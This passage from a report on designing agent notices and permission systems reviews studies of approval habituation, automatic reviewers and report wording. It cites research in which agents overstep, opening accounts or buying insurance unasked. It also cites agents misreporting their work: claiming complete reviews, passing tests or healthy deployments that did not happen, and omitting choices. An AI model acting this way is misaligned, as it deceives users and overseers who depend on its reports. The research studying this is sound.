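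Yu and colleagues offer several arguments for habituation. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient generally. The number of reviews someone had done predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the explanation that the agents steadily improved. The pull requests didn't get smaller, either. They also argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely, and so wouldn't have commented less.

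That last argument is weak, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality and say they can't establish the cause. Their results fit habituation well, but a developer who wants to know whether users have stopped reading prompts needs to test how those users respond to a bad action.

### When users set rules in advance

Standing rules seem to help, because users can decide once about a whole category of actions and then see fewer prompts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans.

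Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant tried to call the airport, add travel insurance, buy a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a language model had flagged in advance, which included all seven overreach actions. Before the day began, the third group set rules for whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

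| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After Yan adjusted for the order of the actions and the differences between them, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

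Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules still left each decision to the user. The rules also explain little of the reduction in prompts. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically, which left at most 13 prompts, and the rules removed only about two of those.

Of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Some participants had told Yan beforehand that an assistant should never do certain things. They later received prompts for 56 such actions and approved 24.

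It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved so much more. The participants most opposed to an action could block it with a "never" rule, so the prompts went to those more open to it. But this can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less, since the total includes everything its "never" rules stopped. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, since these participants spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group that approved everything. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan didn't ask them for their reasons.

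"Overreach" here also doesn't always mean harm. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 allowed the call to the airport, and many may have been glad of it. But the group with standing rules approved each of the seven actions more often when asked, including the public post and reading private messages.

Yan added participants to the group with standing rules after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar among the 94 people assigned before that. A greater limitation is that nobody's money or data was at stake. The day was also too short to show much habituation, which may be why the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Still, that group's results are a reason not to treat fewer prompts as a goal in itself.

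Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a developer can't rely on users to notice that a permission system protects them poorly. Yan recommends telling people what "ask" will mean in practice, for example by showing which actions would trigger a prompt. The agent could also suggest narrower rules based on repeated approvals, such as always allowing messages to one colleague but asking about new recipients.

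### What commercial agents offer

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents for their July 2026 survey and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer whose workings they couldn't see. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an automatic reviewer that is off by default and easy to switch off again once enabled. But the reviewer applies to every tool in a session, so users can't let it handle file edits while making decisions about emails themselves.

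Revoking a permission can be difficult too. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it and remained in the history. Academic proposals are often worse. Only six of the 21 permission systems in the survey clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

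In August 2026, after the survey, Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The reviewer is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to persuade it to approve an action. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user again decides what to approve.

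In a test, Anthropic's reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the failures the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. People also disagree about what such requests authorise, as in the dispute between Robb and Meta.

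When an automatic reviewer approves an agent's actions in the user's place, the user is interrupted less but also doesn't learn of those actions from a prompt. The agent's final message should therefore list the significant actions the reviewer approved. Otherwise, a user who never sees a prompt may assume that nothing important happened.

### Limits, delays and undo

Some safeguards work even if the user reads nothing. The user in the flight-booking case asked for a flight under $400. If the payment software had applied that limit to the whole booking, it would have allowed the $380 ticket and blocked the $25 insurance.

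But with a $370 ticket, the insurance would have fit under the limit, and the user would still have needed a notice. A spending limit also doesn't cover the credit card account, the passport number or the calendar entry, since none costs anything at the time. A flat ban on opening financial accounts would work better for the credit card. Claude Code has similar "hard deny" rules that its reviewer can't override, such as one against sending secrets to an outside service.

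For actions that the user can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown instead of a prompt. The agent announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the user cancels. This interrupts people less, since they don't have to respond, but someone who has left the agent to work will miss a ten-second countdown. A longer delay, such as holding an email for an hour, would give them a better chance to cancel, although an airline may not hold a fare that long.

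An undo function lowers L, because a user who can easily reverse an action loses little by hearing about it later. Claude Code already relies on this when it edits files inside a project without asking, since version control lets programmers review the changes and keeps the earlier versions. If a calendar kept deleted entries for 30 days, an agent could likewise report a deletion afterward instead of asking first.

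An undo function can replace asking the user before acting, but the agent still has to report what it did, because people can't undo something they don't know about. The undo option also has to last until the user has had time to read that report. A two-minute window to retract a message doesn't help someone who checks on the agent in the evening.

### Timing the notices for the flight

The table applies the rule to all six actions, with invented values and an interruption cost of $2.

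| Action | Chance the user would decide otherwise (q) | Loss avoided by hearing now (L) | q × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket that can't be refunded | 0.1 | $200 | $20 | Ask |
| Add the renewing insurance | 0.3 | $120 | $36 | Ask |
| Open the credit card account | 0.7 | $150 | $105 | Ask, or forbid it |
| Send the passport number for an international flight | 0.02 | $50 | $1 | Report |
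| Send the passport number for a domestic flight | 0.4 | $50 | $20 | Ask |
| Delete a calendar entry for good | 0.4 | $50 | $20 | Ask |
| Delete a calendar entry that the user can restore | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 | Report |
| Accept cookies | 0.02 | $1 | $0.02 | Follow a setting |

The agent may need to ask before taking an action in one case and only report the same action in another, so a fixed list of actions that always require approval would be too crude. The agent also has to know whether the action can be undone, such as whether a ticket is refundable or a calendar keeps deleted entries. If it can't find out, it should assume the action is permanent.

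The decisions about the ticket, the insurance and the credit card all come up at the checkout, so the agent can put them on one screen instead of interrupting the user three times. Each decision needs its own answer, because a single "Approve" button would recreate the bundling that worries regulators.

The user may not reply before the fare expires. Horvitz recommends that a program in doubt prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. The agent could then buy the ticket, which the user asked for, and leave out the insurance and the credit card, which the user can add later.

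## Writing the notice in plain language

Once the flight-booking agent has found a good moment to mention the insurance, it still has to choose its wording. "Ancillary product added" and "You're covered!" are both accurate, but neither would help the user decide whether to keep the policy.

### What a notice has to contain

A user needs six pieces of information to act on a notice. The table lists them for the insurance, again assuming that it costs $25 and is fully refundable for two weeks.

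| What the user needs to know | For the insurance | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did or will do | I bought travel insurance | The user doesn't know there is anything to decide |
| What it involved | A yearly policy, on your Visa card | The user can't find the policy or the charge |
| What effect it has | You pay $25 now and every year until you cancel | The user takes it for a single payment |
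| Why | The airline's site offered it and I accepted | The user may think the flight required it |
| Whether the user can undo it, and until when | Full refund until 24 April | The user gives up, or waits too long |
| What the user can do now | A button labeled "Cancel insurance" | The user has to search for a way to cancel |

The verb also has to show whether the action has already happened. "Travel insurance: $25" could be an offer, a pending purchase or a receipt, while "I bought" and "Do you want me to buy" are clear.

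A notice can cover all six items in 14 words. For example, it could read 'Deleted "Dentist, Tuesday 10:00" because it clashed with your flight', with a button labeled "Restore until 10 May".

Shortening the fifth item to "You can undo this" would make it too vague, because that would be true of both easy and laborious repairs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved some permanent loss, 31% were easy to repair, and 29% took the user considerable effort, such as restoring files from a backup.

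A list of required contents doesn't guarantee a good notice. *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (2025) describes an experiment in which software developers struggled both to write explanations for ordinary users and to follow a policy for those explanations. More specific guidance helped little. The study suggests that many of the developers failed to imagine what a non-technical reader needs. A company that gives its developers the six items above should therefore expect some poor notices, and may do better to supply finished sentences with blanks for the amounts and dates.

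### Naming the effect, not just the operation

A notice can name the agent's operation, such as running a command, or its effect, such as a changed file. Approval prompts for programmers often show only the command. Showing only the command contributed to 31 of the 290 cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

In one example, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex's approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched the result. Running it would change one word in one file. The prompt also included an option to turn off approval requests for the editing command, so a user who wanted to allow this one change could easily have allowed many others.

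We can't tell from those 31 cases how often unclear prompts cause harm, because people mostly report the incidents that go badly. In 80 of the reported cases, users had switched the prompts off or approved everything automatically, so better wording wouldn't have helped. On the other hand, most of the reports came from a website for programmers, who should be better than most people at reading commands.

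A notice in plain English also has to describe what the command will do. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in the file "setup.py". A user can easily read the translation "Run the setup script" but can't learn from it what the script will do. The software has to determine the script's effect before it can describe it.

The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of the files that the agent modified, deleted or renamed. In the researchers' demonstration, a malicious script deleted a security log and added an attacker's key to the file that controls who can log in. No description of the command would have revealed these changes. The list reveals them, but it shows the added key as a line starting with "ssh-rsa" in "~/.ssh/authorized_keys", and a non-technical user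 might not realise that this lets a stranger into the computer.

So a notice can describe an action at three levels.

| Operation | Immediate effect | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run a script | Adds a key to the login file | A stranger can log in to your computer |
| Click "Apply now" | Opens a credit card account | You owe a yearly fee, and the application stays on your credit record |
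| Call the calendar's delete function | Removes "Dentist, Tuesday 10:00" | You may miss the appointment |

Consequences matter most to the user but are the hardest to get right. The yearly fee is in the card's terms, so the agent can state it as a fact. It can only guess whether the user will miss the dentist, since they may have already moved the appointment. A sensible rule is to always name the immediate effect and add a consequence when a document or a known rule supports it. The operation can go in the details for programmers and investigators.

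### What to fold away

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask users to approve actions while a task is running. They note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts, so each one has to be short.

A designer could show the raw command, the command with a risk rating, or a summary that expands to show the details. An expert can understand the raw command, but anyone else will understand almost none of it. Users who see a rating such as "High risk" know to be careful, but not what to be careful about. Someone who sees it beside the credit card application may worry about fraud, when the real drawback is a yearly fee.

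An expandable summary is usually the best of these, as long as the important part is visible without expanding it. Most of the Android users interviewed about Google's privacy labels left the collapsed sections closed, and a user with dozens of prompts to answer is even less likely to expand a summary.

The designer can put a detail in the notice's collapsed section if reading it wouldn't change the user's choice. In a notice about insurance, the policy number and the insurer's address can go there, but the renewal and the fact that the user didn't ask for the insurance have to stay visible. The model shouldn't decide this separately for each notice, because a summary that leaves out the renewal looks just as tidy as one that includes it. Software can instead make sure that amounts, recipients and deadlines always appear outside the collapsed section.

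### Reasons that inform and reasons that persuade

The reason needs the most care of the six items, because it can make people agree without helping them judge. In 2014, Tan and colleagues studied the sentence that iPhone developers can add to a permission dialog to explain a request. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) reports that the study tested requests for six kinds of data or phone feature with 772 smartphone users. People approved more requests when they were given a reason, whatever the reason was.

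In a comparison of 568 participants, people approved 74% of permission requests that gave a reason and 66% of those that didn't, according to student slides about Xu's study, *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior*. Participants also saw a request from an invented app, Party Planner, with one of 14 reasons. They rated some reasons higher than others, but approval rates didn't differ significantly between reasons. With only about 40 to 55 people per reason, the study could have missed moderate differences, so it doesn't prove that a reason's content is irrelevant.

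In *Explanation Beats Context* (2021), Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues had 473 people try mock Android apps that asked for a permission either at launch or when a feature needed it, with or without a reason. The estimated approval rate was 74% for requests made at launch without a reason and 92% for requests made when a feature needed the permission, with a reason. Giving a reason had a larger effect than the timing.

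Participants also felt better informed when they saw a reason. But when the researchers asked them to recall it, only 49% of the answers were correct, and 45% were unrelated. A designer who asks users whether they felt well informed may therefore get a yes from people who took in very little. Still, the higher approval may have been sensible, since the researchers had chosen reasonable purposes for each app, and the effects were similar among people who remembered at least one reason.

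The wording of a request somewhat affects how people feel about their decision. In *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025), 960 people each read four of 320 versions of a permission request. People felt slightly better informed (by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale) when they read a specific purpose, such as scanning documents, than when they read that the app needed the permission "to work correctly". The polite phrase "We would like" made people somewhat less likely to approve but didn't change how they rated their decision.

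The study also compares a vague request with one that gives a specific purpose and promises that no personal data will leave the phone. People approved the second request more often and felt more informed, satisfied and in control. They couldn't check the promise from the dialog, so a false one would presumably have worked just as well.

Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, found that the reasons apps gave for requesting location had no effect on people's choices. They showed 2,579 US Android users location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app. Each request came with no reason, an informative one, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising. Afterwards, only 32% could identify the reason in the last request, and even among them the reason made no detectable difference. The apps and choices were hypothetical,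 so people may have read less carefully than they would on their own phones.

Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and add a finding about trust. Reasons that didn't mention advertising could improve people's opinion of the platform even though they didn't change anyone's decision. A company could therefore have a motive to add explanations that don't help its users.

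The participants' choices did vary with the type of app. Of those who shared their location, 91% gave the ride-sharing app their precise position, while 71% gave the news app only an approximate one. They seem to have relied on what they knew about such apps and hardly at all on the developer's sentence.

Reasons inform people if good ones make them more willing to agree to a request and bad ones make them less willing. If people are more willing to agree whenever a reason is given, good or bad, the reasons only persuade them. By this standard, none of these studies shows that developers' reasons helped people tell good requests from bad ones.

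### Disclosing what the system is trying to do

Information can also work against the interests of whoever discloses it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a card and a banner that identified the chatbot as an AI. For a third group, the card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions to persuade them, and disclosed that it had been told to hide this goal.

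| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "This is AI" | 13.1 points |
| "This is AI", plus its goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the people who saw the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the fuller card learned something they couldn't easily have worked out, and they looked for flaws in the arguments more often.

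The experiment shows that people resisted persuasion, but not that they judged the arguments better. The chatbot had been told to use facts and evidence, so some participants may have dismissed good arguments. The fuller card also combined several pieces of information, and the study can't show which of them mattered. Participants had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds, which few commercial products would require.

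*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. In this experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Compared with people who saw no warning, they trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

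The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm explanation, but one difference that matters for anyone writing a notice is that the persuasion card described what the chatbot would do in that conversation, while the flattery warning described what it might do in general. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not apply such a general warning to themselves. By analogy, "This agent may make purchases you did not request" is a poor substitute for "I bought insurance you didn't ask for".

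For the flight-booking agent, this evidence favours giving reasons that include the drawbacks and facts the user can check. "I opened a credit card to get $30 off. It costs $60 a year from next April" lets the user see that keeping the card is a bad deal, whereas "I opened a credit card to save you money" is a sales pitch. If the agent's developer earns a commission on the card, the notice should include that too, since the commission is the closest parallel in this example to the chatbot's hidden instructions.

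The notice should also make clear who wrote the reason. In the 2021 study by Elbitar and colleagues, 37% of participants thought the developer's text came from the phone's operating system, and the researchers recommend putting the app's name in front of it. In an approval prompt, the label "The agent's reason:" would similarly show that the agent wrote the text.

### Three versions of "Your flight is booked"

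The three messages below report the same booking. The details are invented, and the agent has already acted, so the user can only correct what it did. The first version is complete but unreadable:

> I booked your flight from Chicago O'Hare to Toronto Pearson on May 11 at 9:05 a.m. The fare was US$380 after a $30 discount, and it is non-refundable. To get the discount, I opened a credit account in your name. The account has a $60 annual fee starting in month 13, and the credit check will stay on your credit file even if you close the account. I also bought travel protection for $25, which renews every year unless you cancel, and you have 14 days to back out. I sent your passport details to the airline, accepted all cookies, and deleted one calendar event, which you can restore within 30 days.

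The second is short but misleading:

> Your flight is booked for $380, under your $400 limit. I also got you $30 off and added cover in case your plans change.

The third is adequate:

> **I booked your flight, but I also opened a credit card in your name and spent $405, which is $5 over your limit.**
>
> - **Credit card you didn't ask for:** I opened it to get $30 off the flight. It costs $60 a year from next April. You can close it, but the application will stay on your credit record. [Close card]
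> - **Travel insurance you didn't ask for:** $25 now and every year until you cancel. Full refund until 24 April. [Cancel insurance]
> - **Flight:** $380, Chicago to Toronto, Tuesday 11 May, 9:05. No refunds.
> - **Passport number:** I gave it to the airline, which needs it for this flight. You can't undo this.
> - **Calendar:** I deleted "Dentist, Tuesday 10:00" because it clashed with the flight. [Restore until 10 May]
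>
> [See all 40 actions]

The first version contains nearly everything in the third, so most of the changes are to wording and order. "Revolving credit facility" becomes "credit card", and the airport codes become cities. "Establishment of" becomes "I opened", because the noun doesn't show who did it. The 14-day period becomes a date, so the user doesn't have to count days. "Calendar object deletion (1)" is accurate but doesn't identify the appointment, so the user can't tell whether it matters. The cookies move to the full list, assuming the user has set a preference for them and the agent followed it.

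The second version is friendly and easy to read, and each statement in it is true. But the $380 covers only the ticket, and comparing it with the limit suggests that the user has $20 left when they have overspent by $5. "Got you $30 off" sounds like a favour and doesn't mention the credit card. "Added cover" leaves out the price and the renewal. The third version replaces these phrases with the total, the account and the yearly cost.

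The third version also puts the most serious news in its first sentence, for users who read no further. The credit card and the insurance come before the flight details because the user asked for the flight and will probably look for those details anyway. The phrase "you didn't ask for" may embarrass the developer, but it is the quickest way to show users which items need a decision.

The message is still fairly long. If the agent had asked about the card and the insurance at checkout, and the user had refused both, the final message could have been two or three lines. A long list of corrections is often a sign that the agent should have asked earlier.

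### What readability formulas measure

A developer might want to check thousands of such messages automatically, and readability formulas seem to offer a way. One of the best known, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula measures only the length of sentences and words. Length often indicates difficulty, since long sentences are harder to follow and rare words tend to be long. But the formula doesn't measure what the words mean, as these scores show.

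| Sentence | Grade | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Your flight is booked. | −2.2 | It leaves out the credit card |
| Your flight is free. | −2.2 | It is false |
| This card needs a hard pull. | −1.5 | "Hard pull" is jargon for a credit check that other lenders can see |
| I opened a credit card in your name. | 2.3 | It is the only one that tells the user about the account |

The most useful sentence gets the worst score. A team that rewarded its model for low reading grades could end up with less useful messages, like "Your flight is booked". The formulas also work poorly on very short texts, where one long word can change the result, and on lists and buttons, which often lack full stops to mark where sentences end.

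A poor readability score is more informative than a good one. A notice that scores at grade 15 probably needs shorter sentences, and a program can catch this before the notice reaches the user. A good score doesn't show that people will understand the notice, because that depends on what they already know and how they interpret it. To find out, the developer has to ask them.

### Users who read little, use a screen reader or listen

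Some users read with difficulty or in a second language, and many others glance at their phone while doing something else. All of them benefit from a first sentence that makes sense by itself, numbers written as digits, and buttons labeled with what they do. A designer can cover everything except the first sentence and the buttons, then check whether the user could still avoid the worst outcome. In the adequate version, the user would know about the credit card and see how to close it.

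An agent can easily translate its notices or read them aloud, which would help many of these users. But a translation may introduce mistakes. Fixed sentences for payments, deletions and new accounts are safer because the company can have people check each translation in advance.

A screen reader is software that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a braille display. Its users hear one item at a time, so putting the insurance beside the price, as regulators favour, helps them only if it also comes straight after the price in the reading order. They often jump from button to button, and three buttons labeled "Cancel" would sound identical. "Cancel insurance" makes sense on its own. Screen readers may not convey bold type and colour at all, which is another reason to put "you didn't ask for" into words.

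A screen reader may also not announce a new message that appears on the screen unless the developer has marked it as an update. An approval prompt with a ten-second countdown could then expire before a blind user knows it is there.

People who hear a notice through a speaker can't skim it or look back at a figure. Reading the full adequate version aloud would take most of a minute, and many listeners would have forgotten the card's fee by the time they heard about the dentist. A spoken version could begin: "I booked your flight to Toronto. I also opened a credit card in your name, and I spent 405 dollars, five more than your limit. Do you want to hear about the card first?"

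The agent should ask about one decision at a time, because a "yes" after three questions could refer to any of them. It should repeat what it is about to do before it closes an account or cancels a policy, in case it misheard. Other people in the room may be listening, so medical appointments and card details are better left for the written copy. The agent should send that copy in any case, so that the user has the dates and amounts.

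## Keeping the notice true to what the agent did

If a language model wrote the message about the flight from memory, "Full refund until 24 April" could be a guess that looks as reliable as a fact.

Older software rarely had trouble keeping its notices accurate. Google wrote the text of Android's permission list in advance, and the phone enforced it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that research on trust in automation has always assumed a display that somebody designed. An agent's plan, commentary and final report, by contrast, come from the same process whose behaviour they describe. The nearest precedent is Apple's privacy labels, in which developers describe their own apps, often wrongly.

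A report can mislead its reader in several ways:

- It leaves out something the agent did. "Your flight is booked" omits the credit card.
- It claims work the agent didn't do. "I compared all the airlines" is false if the agent opened only one airline's site.
- It is silent about a choice. Suppose the user has a personal Visa card and a work one, and the agent charges the work card. "Paid with your Visa" is true but hides the fact that the agent had to pick.

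*AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave, similarly distinguishes agents that flag an assumption from agents that treat it as established. Silence is the hardest of these problems to detect, because the log may not show the card that the agent passed over.

### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection. About 83% of them used Claude Code, and most of the rest used OpenCode, Codex or Gemini CLI. The researchers treated the agent's last message as its report, had a language model split it into claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They defined omission as the share of actions that no claim refers to:

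omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) ÷ (all actions in the log)

Average omission was 0.906, so the reports mentioned roughly one action in eleven, mostly because they were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session omits at least 55 actions, for an omission score of at least 0.93.

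The flight-booking case shows why the score is a poor measure of quality. The adequate message in the previous section covers five of the 40 actions (the ticket, the insurance, the credit card, the passport number and the calendar entry), so its omission is 1 − 5/40, or 0.875. A message that listed only five fare pages would get the same score. A developer can fix this by counting only significant actions. If those are the same five, the adequate message scores 0, "Your flight is booked" scores 0.8, and the list of fare pages scores 1.

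The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. The researchers compared this list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the list includes wrong items or misses real ones. The average was 0.202. The report's length limits this score too, since a reader who correctly lists four of 59 actions and nothing else gets only 0.13.

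A thin report was a weak warning sign, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. More worryingly, agents dropped about 28% of the steps they had announced, and the further they departed from their plan, the more the final report resembled the plan instead of the log. A user who had approved the plan would then have little reason to suspect a change. But this measure of resemblance compares only the types and order of actions, and it is coarse when a report makes four claims.

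Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. A language model judged 35.3% of the claims unsupported by the log, but when a human checked 99 claims, the two agreed only 56% of the time. The model accepted 67% of these claims, while the human accepted 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, though some individual cases are clear. For example, one agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

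Even a short report could tell the user more. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 37 programming tasks and used a language model to write 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A model that read only the agents' reports scored 52.0% on these questions, while one that read the full record scored 92.7%. The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could have included the information in their reports. When they leave it out, users have to know what to ask.

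When a model with access to the full record rewrote some of the reports at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points, so brevity doesn't explain the whole gap. Often the report had mentioned an event but given too little detail. Adding a bare mention made no measurable difference, while adding evidence raised scores by 19 points. However, the researchers knew the correct answers when they selected that evidence. For the flight, "I also arranged some cover" would be a bare mention, and the price and renewal date would be the missing evidence.

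Most of the agents in this study ran on HY4-preview, and a smaller check with DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a similar gap. The tasks weren't a random sample. The readers were language models, and people might learn more or less from the reports, depending on how closely they read and how well they know the project.

### Claims of work that the agent didn't do

For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files, with tasks such as auditing a billing service for security problems or checking a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. By this generous standard, the agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140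 runs.

An incomplete review needn't mislead anyone if the agent admits the gap, and the prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. Yet in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The table shows the rounded results for all 12 models.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Incomplete runs that claimed a complete review | Incomplete runs that didn't disclose the gap | Incomplete runs that misled in either way |
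|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
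| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 82% |

Grok-4.6 misled the user in three quarters of its incomplete runs by not disclosing the gap, yet a test that counted only false statements would rank it as by far the most honest model. Claude Opus 5 instead falsely claimed a complete review in most of its incomplete runs, and it never left a gap unmentioned without making that claim.

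The false claims also hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents missed 58% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% in runs where they read something from every file. Agents missed even more (77%) in runs where they admitted a gap, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates don't apply to agents in general. The researchers designed five demanding tasks, partly by testing them on Claude Opus, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A language model judged whether each report misled the reader. Gemini refused three of the tasks, so it had only 40 runs. Some of the other models already have successors.

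Smyth and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training that rewards a report that sounds complete over one that admits a gap. They didn't test this, but it would help explain why results are much better on small tasks, where finishing the work is as easy as claiming to have finished. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave agents one-line instructions in small software projects and counted the runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 combinations of model and software never did. But with three runs per scenario, the test could easily miss a problem that occurs one time in twenty.

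In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports, and three or more in 13%. The developers had chosen to share their sessions from public projects, so the 37.24% figure may not hold for companies' private software. The researchers also don't break it down by model.

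Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version. Users had to send an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out such a problem. Because these cases all began with a challenge, they provide little evidence about false claims that nobody noticed.

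Complaints from users have the same limitation. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly from communities about coding agents and language models, and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing the person who had delegated a task to it. Misreported actions made up 10.3% of these descriptions. This is a share of complaints rather than tasks, and it leaves out false reports that users didn't catch. The posts cover many products, so the figure can't be tied to particular models. In a survey of 73 experienced users, the failures they considered most serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice.

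### Silence about a choice

When a request is ambiguous, an agent has to ask the user or choose for itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name. In their view, an agent may act if it has seen that its assumption is correct, if the user has settled the question, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

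To test the last option, they gave 13 models a way to reverse the action. The search showed one matching record but gave the total as two. Twelve models acted in at least some runs, and 11 of them told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs. The scoring was lenient, since any final message containing a word like "two" or "another" counted as telling the user.

Some models acted more often when they could undo the action, but they rarely told the user what they had assumed, so the user would have had no reason to undo it.

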